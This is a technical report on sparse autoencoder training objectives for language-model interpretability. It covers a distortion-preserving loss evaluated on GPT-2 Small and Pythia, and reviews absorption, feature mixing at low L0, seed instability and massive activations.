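|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1.5, 1) | 0.25 | 0.037 | 0 | 0.037 |
| diag(1, 1.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| diag(0.5, 1) | 0.25 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |

The formal proof generalizes the first two rows by replacing 1 with any positive number a and 0.5 with any positive error δ. In every case, the two total distortions are equal, but each reconstruction is better on one target and worse on the other. Someone who cares about only one target would therefore clearly prefer one of two SAEs that have identical scores on standard measures.

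This report adds the third row to the published example. That row has the same squared error and L0 but more than twice the total distortion, because shrinking this entry changes the readout more than enlarging it by the same amount does. So a training loss can lower even the total distortion without lowering squared error.

Distortion measures disagreement with the original predictions, even when the new predictions are more accurate. In the first row, the new prediction of 0.692 is closer to the true value of 1 than the original 0.5, but the loss still penalises the change. An SAE with low distortion preserves what a readout could get from the original activations, including the readout's mistakes.

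A perfect reconstruction has no distortion, and a small squared error guarantees a small distortion as long as the activations stay within a fixed size. But this guarantee can be very loose. In the first row of the table, it allows a distortion of up to 1.56, about forty times the actual value.

### The new loss term

The DPSAE is a standard BatchTopK SAE whose training loss combines ordinary reconstruction error with the readout distortion, weighted by γ. The distortion is divided by the size of the original readouts' predictions, so it is a relative error.

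Training estimates the distortion from random targets. Each target assigns a random number to every token in a group, with no direction favoured over any other. Training therefore needs no labels, but the loss gives no extra weight to concepts people care about. A target such as "this token is part of a French text" counts no more than a random pattern of numbers over the same tokens.

The ridge penalty has to be fairly strong for the measure to work. The main evaluation divides tokens into groups of 128, and GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 entries, so a readout has more weights than tokens to fit. With almost no penalty, it could fit nearly any target from either the original activations or the reconstruction. Both prediction operators would then be close to the identity matrix, and the distortion would be close to zero however poor the reconstruction was. The developer therefore chose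 λ so that the diagonal entries of K_X averaged 0.25, well below the 1 they would have with a perfect fit.

### What the theory predicts

The main theorem about this loss replaces the sparsity constraint with a simpler one. It asks which reconstruction has the lowest distortion if all of the reconstructed activations must lie in a space of only r dimensions. To answer this, it splits X into independent modes, which are patterns of variation ordered by their strength σ. This is the same decomposition that principal component analysis (PCA) uses. For each mode, let

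$$q_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2 + n\lambda}$$

Keeping the r strongest modes gives the lowest possible distortion, which is the sum of q_i² over the modes left out. PCA, which minimises squared error, keeps the same modes.

Squared error and the distortion differ in how much they penalize leaving out a mode. Suppose nλ is 1 and three modes have σ² of 100, 9 and 1. Omitting them adds 100, 9 and 1 to the squared error, but only 0.98, 0.81 and 0.25 to the distortion. The order is the same, but under the distortion the strongest mode counts only slightly more than the second. This is because a ridge readout can already use a mode almost fully above a certain strength, so extra strength hardly matters.

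Weighting the loss can change how the modes rank. If the developer declares in advance that targets along the third mode count four times as much, omitting that mode adds 4 × 0.25, or 1.0, to the loss, and it becomes the most valuable of the three. So under the dimension limit, the loss favors the same modes as squared error unless the developer declares a preference among targets.

An SAE faces a different constraint, because it can use a different handful of latents on every token and its outputs need not lie in a small space. The developer tested this case on synthetic data with a TopK constraint. The unweighted loss lowered distortion in all ten runs, by 8.9% to 21.7%, with a median of 15.5%. But it also raised the median reconstruction error by 12.4%.

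The weighted loss lowered distortion on the targets it was meant to protect by a median of 24% to 27%, depending on the weight. This held for combinations of those targets that were not used in training. The reduction hardly changed as the weight rose from 0.25 to 4 times a reference value, so the sparse system showed no sign of the sharp switch that the theorem predicts at a particular weight.

### Three matched pairs on GPT-2 Small

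The language-model experiment used the unweighted loss. Its SAEs were trained on the residual stream after block 8 of GPT-2 Small and had 16,384 latents, with an average of 32 active per token.

The developer first fixed a rule for choosing γ: take the smallest weight that reduced distortion by at least 10% and raised NMSE by no more than 1%, compared with a matched SAE trained on reconstruction error alone. The developer then tested seven weights from 0.03125 to 1 in training runs of 25 million tokens, and the rule selected the smallest, 0.03125. Fixing the rule in advance prevented the developer from picking whichever weight happened to look best in the final results.

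The main experiment then used three new pairs of SAEs, each trained on 100 million tokens. Both SAEs in a pair had the same initial weights and were trained on the same tokens in the same order, and only the loss differed. On text not used to choose γ, the DPSAEs had 10.6%, 11.4% and 10.8% less readout distortion than the other SAEs in their pairs, with 95% intervals of about ±0.5 percentage points. The DPSAEs' reconstruction error was 0.1% to 0.3% lower, and L0 differed by about 0.01 or less.

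The objective therefore met its aim, and neither reconstruction nor sparsity can explain the result. The size of the reduction partly reflects the selection rule, which required only that it be at least 10%. Earlier runs with γ at 0.25 reduced distortion by about 24% but raised NMSE by about 7%.

The DPSAE also kept its advantage in all three pairs when the developer changed the measurement to use a stronger or weaker ridge penalty, groups of 64 or 256 tokens, or tokens shuffled across documents. The extra loss made each training step about 21% slower, not counting the time to run GPT-2.

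Two follow-up experiments were inconclusive. In the first, the developer tested whether a simpler loss, which weights the reconstruction error by a fixed matrix computed from the activations, would work as well. Of the two fixed weightings in the main comparison, one changed distortion by less than 1% and the other made it about 12% worse. But neither matched the DPSAE's reconstruction error, so the comparison doesn't show whether the simpler loss works as well.

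The second was an attempt to repeat the experiment with JumpReLU SAEs. Every setting missed the target L0, and in the worst runs about half of the latents were dead. The three-pair result was therefore shown only for BatchTopK SAEs at one layer of one small model.

### Which readouts improved

An average reduction of 11% could mean that every readout improved a little or that some improved a lot while others got worse. The developer drew 4,096 random targets for each group of tokens and compared the two SAEs on each target. The developer counted a difference only if it exceeded 5% of the ordinary SAE's average error for that group.

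The DPSAE was clearly better on 67% to 69% of the targets, the ordinary SAE was clearly better on 9% to 10%, and the rest showed no clear difference. Every group contained some targets on which the ordinary SAE was clearly better. As in the two-token example, each SAE does better on some targets, but on this larger scale the DPSAE does better far more often than it does worse.

The targets that improved in one pair barely predict which improved in another. About 32.7% of targets favoured the DPSAE in all three pairs, compared with the 31.8% expected if the pairs were unrelated. The loss seems to improve readouts in general, with no sign that it always preserves the same directions. This makes a consistent gain on a particular labelled concept less likely.

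### Putting the reconstruction back into GPT-2

The distortion measure lets each readout adapt to the reconstruction it receives, but GPT-2's later layers have fixed weights that were trained on the original activations. The developer therefore also ran GPT-2 with each SAE's output in place of the activation at block 8.

The main test compared GPT-2's next-token probabilities with and without the replacement on 2,048 passages of ordinary text. It used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. Before looking at this text, the developer decided that the DPSAE would pass if its divergence was at most 1% higher than the ordinary SAE's. It passed in all three pairs, with a divergence 1% to 2.6% lower than the ordinary SAE's.

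A second test used indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. GPT-2 Small got 99.7% of the developer's 2,048 IOI prompts right when nothing was replaced. In every pair, it made more mistakes with the DPSAE's reconstruction than with the ordinary SAE's.

| Pair | Fall in readout distortion | NMSE relative to ordinary SAE | KL relative to ordinary SAE | Change in IOI accuracy (percentage points) |
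|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6% | 0.9975 | 0.9905 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 11.4% | 0.9967 | 0.9744 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 10.8% | 0.9988 | 0.9777 | −1.5 |

The IOI losses are small but consistent across the three pairs, and every 95% interval excludes zero. In every pair, the DPSAE also moved GPT-2's preference for the right name over the wrong one further from its original value. An SAE can therefore be slightly better on average text but slightly worse on a specific skill.

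The two-token example suggests how this could happen. Suppose an SAE swapped the two entries of every activation, turning (1, 0) into (0, 1) and vice versa. The squared error would be 4, which is very high, but the readout distortion would be zero. A readout fitted to the swapped activations would swap its weights and make the same predictions, whereas a layer with fixed weights would use the wrong entry.

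The same holds for any rotation of the activations. Harvey and colleagues point out that rotation does not affect the accuracy of a linear readout with this kind of penalty. In a DPSAE, the reconstruction term rules out large rotations because they would cause large errors. But between two small errors, the distortion term favours the one that a new readout can undo more easily, even if it is worse for GPT-2's own later layers. No experiment traced the IOI losses to specific errors, so it is unknown whether this caused them.

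### Sparse probing on Pythia

The sparse probing test used Pythia-160M rather than GPT-2, with one matched pair of SAEs trained on 25 million tokens each. They had the same width, target L0 and γ as the GPT-2 SAEs. The two Pythia SAEs had almost identical L0, and the DPSAE's reconstruction error was 0.3% higher. In a one-pair check at this layer of Pythia, the DPSAE loss reduced readout distortion by 9.1%, close to its effect on GPT-2.

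The benchmark was sae-probes, with the 113 labelled tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. Some tasks are closely related, so the developer sorted them into 60 families and gave each family equal weight. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the difference in AUC between the two SAEs for probes on five latents. The developer ran each probe with ten random seeds.

The DPSAE's average AUC was 0.0039 lower (95% interval: 0.0012 to 0.0069 lower). Its average was lower with all ten probe seeds, by between 0.0009 and 0.0066. It scored higher on 29 of the 60 families, so the decline was not consistent across families. Probes on one or two latents showed no gain either.

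The developer also fitted ordinary probes, with no limit on the number of inputs, to the full reconstruction and to all the latent values. The difference between the two SAEs was close to zero in both cases.

### Preserved information and concentrated information

A lack of improvement on five-latent probes should not be surprising, because the DPSAE's loss rewards preserving information in the reconstruction as a whole, while a sparse probe needs that information to be concentrated in a few latents.

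Suppose two hypothetical SAEs preserve equally well whether a text is in French. The first has one latent that fires on all French text, while the second has twenty latents that each fire on French text about a different topic, with the topics equally common. A readout that can use every latent detects French perfectly in both SAEs, because it can add up the twenty latents in the second. A probe limited to five latents also detects French perfectly in the first SAE, but in the second it detects only a quarter of the French texts and can't distinguish the rest from non-French texts, which gives an AUC of about 0.63.

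If the two SAEs produce the same reconstruction, they also have the same readout distortion, because the loss does not depend on which latents produced the reconstruction. Nothing in the DPSAE's objective would push the second SAE towards the first.

An experiment by Chanin shows that a benchmark score can also stay the same when an SAE's reconstruction is ruined. He shuffled the decoder of a trained Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent contributed some other latent's direction to the output. This ruins the reconstruction, and presumably most readouts from it. But the average accuracy on sae-probes was 0.881 both before and after, because the benchmark uses only the latent values. The main RAVEL score, which depends on the decoder, fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

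There is also evidence that real SAEs spread concepts over several latents. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes improve when they can use more latents. On a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, Chanin measured an average probe accuracy of 0.763 with one latent and 0.800 with five. Part of that rise could come from giving the probe more inputs to combine, but a rise would also be expected if single latents hold only part of a concept.

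This explanation covers only part of the Pythia result. If the DPSAE had preserved more information about the 113 tasks without concentrating it, probes on the full reconstruction should have improved while the five-latent probes stayed flat. But the full-reconstruction probes didn't improve either, so in this pair there seems to have been little additional information about the labelled concepts to concentrate.

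One possible reason is that the benchmark's concepts were already easy to read from the ordinary SAE's reconstruction, leaving the new loss little to add. Another is that the loss is spread over random targets, and gains on those may have little to do with the few patterns that people label. Training a DPSAE with the weighted loss, using weights taken from real concepts, would test the second possibility. So far, only the synthetic experiments have used the weighted loss.

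The result is also limited because the developer ran none of the SAEBench evaluations that edit latents and decode the result. A loss on the SAE's output seems more likely to affect those evaluations, especially RAVEL.

### What one pair can show

The Pythia result doesn't establish that the DPSAE loss harms sparse probing, even though the interval around the difference excludes zero. The interval reflects only how much the difference would vary with a different set of task families, not how much it would vary if the SAEs were retrained. The ten probe seeds don't measure variation from retraining either, because all ten were used with the same two SAEs.

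A new initialisation could change or reverse the difference. If the loss had no effect on sparse probing, one SAE in any single pair would still score higher, and in about half of such pairs it would be the ordinary SAE.

Chanin estimates that, for sae-probes with five latents, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about 0.008 in accuracy before scoring noise alone becomes an unlikely explanation. The Pythia difference is about half that, but the comparison is loose because the Pythia test measured AUC and averaged over ten scorings, which removes much of that noise.

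Averaging over scorings does not reduce differences between training runs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. The same variant was best across all three seeds for probes with five latents, but the best variant was different for each seed when probes used sixteen.

The developer had planned to train more Pythia pairs only if the first showed an improvement. It did not, so they stopped after one. This saved computing time, but chance variation in a single pair could have hidden a small real benefit. The GPT-2 results are more reliable because distortion and IOI accuracy both fell in all three separately trained pairs. For sparse probing, the single Pythia pair is enough to reject the idea that preserving readouts automatically produces cleaner latents, but not to establish whether the training loss slightly raises the score on average, slightly lowers it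 or has no effect.

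## Why can the loss fall without better features?

The two-token example in the previous section showed that two reconstructions can have equal error but preserve different readouts. A bigger problem is that latents that match no feature can have a lower loss than latents that match the features exactly. This happens when a specific latent takes over part of a general one, when an SAE with too few active latents mixes features together, and when a flexible encoder fits noise. Many different sets of latents can also have almost the same loss, so the loss does little to identify the correct set. Most of the evidence comes from synthetic data, where researchers can check each latent against the true features.

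### Absorption

A short calculation shows why a sparsity penalty favours absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases.

In the earlier example, the feature "starts with S" has direction p and the feature "short" has direction c. Both directions have length one, and they are at right angles. Every word that starts with S adds p to the activation, and "short" also adds c. "Short" makes up 20% of the S-words in the text.

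If the SAE has a separate latent for each direction, one latent fires on most S-words and both fire on "short", each with a value of 1. Over all S-words, the average L0 and the average L1 are both 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.

The decoder direction of the "short" latent could instead be (p + c)/√2, which also has length one. With a value of √2, this merged latent reproduces "short" by itself, so the S latent can stay off. An ordinary encoder can do this, because with encoder weights p − c, the S latent has a value of 1 on other S-words and 0 on "short".

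| | Separate latents | Merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Average L0 on S-words | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Average L1 on S-words | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| Share of S-words on which the S latent fires | 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a probe on the S latent | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy of a probe on both latents | 100% | 100% |

The merged version has the lower loss whether the penalty is on L0 or L1. But a probe that uses only the S latent misses "short". If half of the test words start with S, the probe classifies 80% of them and all of the other words correctly, for an accuracy of 90%. A probe on both latents loses no accuracy, because one of the two fires on every S-word. SAEBench's absorption formula gives "short" the worst value, 1, because the merged latent supplies the whole S direction. If words appeared in the evaluation at the same frequencies, the SAE's absorption score would be 0.8.

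Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this fault absorption and proved a more general version of the result in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They let absorption vary from δ = 0 (none) to δ = 1 (complete), with encoder weights p − δc for the S latent and a decoder direction c + δp for the "short" latent. Reconstruction is perfect at every δ, while L1 falls steadily as δ rises, so gradient descent can move towards complete absorption in small steps. They allow decoder directions to grow longer, which would bring the average L1 in the example down to 1.0. If the directions must have length one, L1 on "short" is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which also falls steadily, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1.

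Absorption can lower the loss even in a TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, because it frees one of the k places for a latent that reconstructs something else in the activation. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs as well.

Toy experiments show that absorption depends on which features fire together. An SAE with four latents was trained on four features at right angles. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When one feature (the specific one) could fire only together with another (the general one), the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific feature's latent and still recovered the two unrelated features. Even when the specific feature fired without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent's activation dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs that contained both.

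#### Absorption in language-model SAEs

Chanin and colleagues studied a Gemma Scope SAE in which one latent seemed to detect words that start with S. It fired on most of these words but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The S-word latent had an F1 score of 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of a latent's activations that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases on which it fires).

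This second latent's decoder direction was about a fifth as aligned with the S direction as the main latent's, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Setting it to zero damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect.

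"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found it more common in wider SAEs and at lower L0. No Gemma Scope SAE matched the F1 score of an ordinary probe at identifying first letters. Absorption explains only part of that gap, because some SAEs also split a letter into separate latents, such as one for capital L and another for lowercase l.

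Absorption should lower SAEBench's absorption score and its score for sparse probing with one latent. Experiments show this link directly for first letters, but it is mostly assumed for other concepts. SAEBench's results fit it poorly, since its ReLU SAEs have the most absorption but some of the best one-latent probing scores. One possible reason is that SAEBench averages each latent's activations over the text, so a latent for "this text is about nursing" can miss a few words and still have a high average. In sae-probes, missing the last token would lower the score more.

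The nested loss of Matryoshka SAEs is the best-known attempt to remove absorption by changing the objective.

### Too low an L0

Absorption makes the latents sparser without changing the reconstruction error. If the researcher fixes L0 below the number of active features, the SAE can lower its error by mixing features.

Suppose two features have directions a and b, again of length one and at right angles. A quarter of the tokens contain only a, a quarter contain only b, and half contain both. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per token. If the latents match the features, the SAE reconstructs the single-feature tokens exactly and misses one feature on each token that contains both. The squared error is therefore 1 on half of the tokens, or 0.5 on average.

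If the b latent's direction becomes (a + b)/√2, the SAE exactly reconstructs tokens with both features and tokens with only a, and has an error of 0.5 on tokens with only b. The average error is 0.125, a quarter of the error with the correct latents. But no latent represents b any more, and the a latent is inactive on two thirds of the tokens that contain a. Neither feature implies the other here, so the problem is wider than absorption and requires only that the features often occur together.

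Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *Sparse but Wrong* shows the same effect in larger toy models. One has 50 orthogonal features with randomly correlated activations, and about 11 are active at a time. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. That SAE's mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one, although their latents bore little resemblance to the features.

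Poor optimisation can't explain these results. In a smaller model with five features and a true L0 of 2, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. One feature was correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four each picked up a component of it, which was negative when the correlation was negative. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a small component of "not Harry Potter" because French poetry and Harry Potter rarely occur together.

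SAEs are usually compared by reconstruction error at equal L0. If that L0 is lower than the true average number of features active per input, an SAE with the correct latents will have higher error than one whose latents mix features. A new design with lower error may therefore have learned better features or a more effective way of mixing them.

#### The right L0 for a language model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so the evidence from language models is indirect. *Sparse but Wrong* reports results for BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained at many values of L0 on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the average F1 on the sae-probes tasks was highest at an L0 of around 200, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

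A second measurement, the overlap between decoder directions and arbitrary activations, connects this peak to mixing. Most features are absent from any given activation, so the decoder directions of clean latents should usually have almost no overlap with it, and those of mixed latents should have more. In the toy model, this overlap was smallest at the true L0. In the language models, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, close to where probing results were best.

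There is good evidence from real models that a low L0 is linked to worse sparse probing. The cause is probably that latents mix several features, but this is not proven, because a lower L0 also increases absorption and loses more of the activation. Mixed latents presumably lower RAVEL, SCR and TPP scores too, since editing a mixed latent changes several features at once.

There may also be no single correct L0. Chanin and colleagues found the best first-letter latents at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the later ones, well below 200. They used different SAEs and a different task, and they warned against treating these figures as optimal. *Sparse but Wrong* also contains signs that at an L0 of 750 some latents become cleaner while others become more mixed. This may explain JumpReLU's advantage at high L0, because each latent can settle at its own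 firing rate.

### Fitting noise from superposition

The features in these toy models are at right angles, whereas features in superposition overlap. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger synthetic test to examine how this overlap affects SAEs.

The synthetic model has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Each activation is a sum of about 34 feature directions on average, plus a constant. A few features are common and most are rare. In total, 10,880 features belong to 128 trees, in which a child can fire only if its parent does and siblings never fire together. For example, "golden retriever" implies "dog", and "dog" rules out "bird". Features also have weak random correlations with each other. The average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate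 that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would need about a billion features to be equally crowded.

The experiment compared five kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 latents: ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit. Each kind was trained at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds per value. A controller adjusted the sparsity penalties during training so that L0 matched across the kinds. Two measures compared the latents with the ground-truth features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a feature and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. The F1 score measures how well each latent detects its closest feature.

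SAEs with better reconstruction did not have better latents. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite explaining relatively little variance, while Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but scored poorly on both metrics. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs had similar results, which fell between those two.

#### How Matching Pursuit lowers the error

An ordinary SAE computes all its latents at once. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder for a total of k steps. It trains on plain squared error with k fixed, so its objective is nearly the same as TopK's.

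After the first few steps, the remainder is partly interference between overlapping directions. With thousands of latents to choose from, one will usually fit the remainder a little by chance. If its cosine similarity with the remainder is 0.15, subtracting its contribution removes 0.15², or about 2%, of the remaining squared error, so firing this latent lowers the loss even if the matching feature is absent.

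Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the features the same. Features overlap more in fewer dimensions. In 256 dimensions, the typical closest cosine similarity would be about 0.26, and the same kind of false match would remove about 7% of the remaining error. As overlap increased, the Matching Pursuit SAE explained more variance, but its MCC and F1 fell. Every other kind of SAE explained less variance.

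More correlation between features had a similar but milder effect. Most SAEs explained more variance but had slightly lower F1, as expected from the argument about mixing.

The ranking of designs depends on the synthetic data. When feature strengths varied widely, the plain ReLU SAE had the best MCC, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why. They also had to guess how many features a real model has and how strongly they are correlated.

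#### The gap to supervised probes

The best SAE, a Matryoshka, reached an F1 of only about 0.88, while logistic regression on the same activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. A linear method could therefore recover information that the SAEs failed to isolate.

Every feature in this data is a direction by construction, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs' designs and training are at fault. SAEs are often defended on the grounds that language models may not store their concepts as directions. The result shows that SAEs can fail even when features are directions, but it doesn't show whether language models store concepts that way. The SAEs also had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, which encourages mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept them narrow on purpose because they expect real SAEs to have fewer latents than there are features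 too.

Fitting noise should lower sparse probing scores most directly, because it adds false activations. The drop in F1 shows this on synthetic data. For language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite earlier work in which Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed well but did poorly on SAEBench. Noise is presumed to be the reason, since researchers can't vary the overlap in a trained language model. Chanin has since trained SAEs on the same synthetic data to check the benchmarks themselves.

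### Different seeds, different latents

SAEs trained on the same data can learn different latents, which suggests that the loss doesn't pick out one correct set. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed that sets the initial weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. They found similar disagreement across three language models and several SAE designs. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at similar sparsity. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE provides one useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

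Two SAEs can learn different latents without either being worse. Suppose a concept varies within a plane, such as a position on a circle, with every direction equally common. Four latents that point up, down, left and right can reproduce any point with at most two of them active. Rotating all four by the same angle preserves this ability and leaves the average L0 and L1 unchanged. The loss is the same at every angle, so the angle an SAE learns depends on its initial weights.

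A benchmark score may still depend on the angle of the SAE's latents. If a labelled concept corresponds to "up", it has its own latent in the unrotated SAE. In an SAE rotated by 45°, two latents share the concept equally, and each also fires for other things.

#### Unstable latents and shared subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs of this in GPT-2. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each and counted how often each latent reappeared in other runs. A latent counted as reappearing if another SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%, much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but their SAE had eight times as many latents and was trained on a different, larger model.

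The average doesn't show that many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

The decoder directions of the unstable latents lay in a smaller part of the activation space than those of the stable latents. This part was much the same in every run, but each SAE divided it up differently. A classifier that separated unstable from other directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another. In a synthetic test with known features confined to a small subspace, the SAEs also recovered the subspace but not the individual features.

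Unstable latents contributed little to the SAE's output. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones fire. Switching off the stable latents still harmed both reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more. The unstable latents therefore do little to lower the loss, however the SAE arranges them.

Stable latents scored higher on autointerp, an external score, and had 4.5 times as many perfect scores as unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents more often concerned the surface of the text, with 38.9% mentioning substrings, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. It is unclear whether instability itself lowers the scores or latents of this kind are harder to describe.

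Making an SAE more stable doesn't seem to improve its benchmark scores much. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from many runs, built a new SAE from the most reproducible ones and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as usual and was competitive with a standard TopK SAE on SAEBench. If instability were the main cause of low benchmark scores, the new SAE should have scored clearly higher.

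#### More training data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a strict one-to-one match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million.

Training the SAEs on less data had little consistent effect on their SAEBench scores. Sparse probing and TPP stayed close to the reference even at 5 million tokens. Absorption, autointerp, SCR, RAVEL and unlearning varied more, but with no consistent trend, and the SAEs trained on less data often beat the reference on absorption. Two SAEs can therefore have similar, typical benchmark scores even when almost none of their latents match.

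Ghosh and colleagues also proved when more data would make two SAEs agree. The runs must share an objective, their average losses must converge to the same function as data grows, and training must come close to the minimum. Every set of latents with the lowest possible loss must also contain the same directions, apart from their order. More data can't make this last condition true. It fails in the example of the plane, where every angle gives the same loss, so even unlimited data wouldn't determine the angle.

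### Massive activations

Part of the disagreement between seeds is caused by massive activations, a few extremely large values that language models produce in certain entries at certain tokens, often the first one in a text. They can dominate the variation in the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that the first principal component (PC1), the direction of greatest variation, accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers studied.

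An SAE can reproduce PC1 in infinitely many ways. Let v be the direction of PC1 and u any direction perpendicular to it. One latent along v with value x gives xv. Two latents with directions (v + u)/√2 and (v − u)/√2, each with value x/√2, also give xv because their u components cancel. TopK allows either version as long as there are spare active latents, and different seeds produce different choices of u. Delisle and Tan call such partly aligned latents "tiles".

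Tiles make up only about 1% of the latents, but they seem very important because switching one off leaves the u part of its partner uncancelled, which makes the model's predictions worse. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by the size of this effect. Across five models, including GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents drawn at random. A researcher who studied only the top-ranked latents would therefore mostly be studying ones that depend on the random seed.

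An L1 penalty should reduce the problem. The single latent in the example costs x, while the pair costs √2x. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared in other runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. L0 and the reconstruction error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. The result across designs also fits, as these shares of the top 50 latents that reappear in another run show:

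| Model | PC1's share of variance | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11% | 100% |
| Pythia-160M | 93% | 9% | 9.5% | 14.5% | 87% | 96.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 80.5% | 72.5% | 76% | 79% | 97% |

However, the example with two latents is too simple to explain all of this. It suggests that the penalty would replace the tiles with one latent along PC1, but the number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to 1,307 per SAE, and these latents became far more similar between seeds.

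A more direct remedy is to remove PC1 before the SAE sees the activation and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, but the share across the whole SAE stayed at 44–68%. Massive activations therefore explain why the most important latents disagree, but not most of the general disagreement. Delisle and Tan also used only 5 million tokens of text, and Ghosh and colleagues found very few strict matches with that amount.

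Massive activations also distort the reconstruction measures. Suppose the first principal component (PC1) carries 97% of the variance, and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly but misses 14% of the remaining variance. The SAE then misses only 0.14 × 3%, or 0.42%, of the total, so its explained variance is 99.58%. These are roughly the figures for GPT-2. In the most extreme case, Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

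Tiles should mainly lower scores on evaluations that edit latents, such as RAVEL, SCR and TPP, because changing one tile upsets a cancellation unrelated to the concept. The damage to the model's predictions has been measured, but the effect on these scores is presumed. This effect is probably small in the SAEBench results for Gemma-2-2B, where most of the top latents reappear under every design.

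### What each encoder can detect

A given SAE may be unable to detect some features, whatever its loss. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that each type of encoder can detect only concepts with a certain geometry.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires exactly when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, so the inputs that activate it are those on one side of a flat boundary. Such a latent can pick out a concept that is linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide it from everything else.

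Suppose three concepts lie along one line, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. Any latent that fires at 2 must also fire at 1 or at 3, so no single latent can isolate the middle concept. Using the latent's exact value doesn't help, because a one-latent probe's prediction either only rises or only falls as that value increases. A probe on two latents can succeed if one starts to fire at 1.5 and the other at 2.5, because only the middle concept activates the first without the second.

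A TopK SAE keeps only the k latents with the largest values. Leaving biases aside, an activation's direction from the origin determines which latents those are, so concepts need to differ in direction to activate different latents. Multiplying an activation by 2 or 3 scales every latent's value equally, so three concepts at different distances along the same direction would activate the same latents. The fixed k also suits concepts that all need about the same number of dimensions, but real concepts may differ. The truth of a statement might need only one dimension, while a style of role-play might need many.

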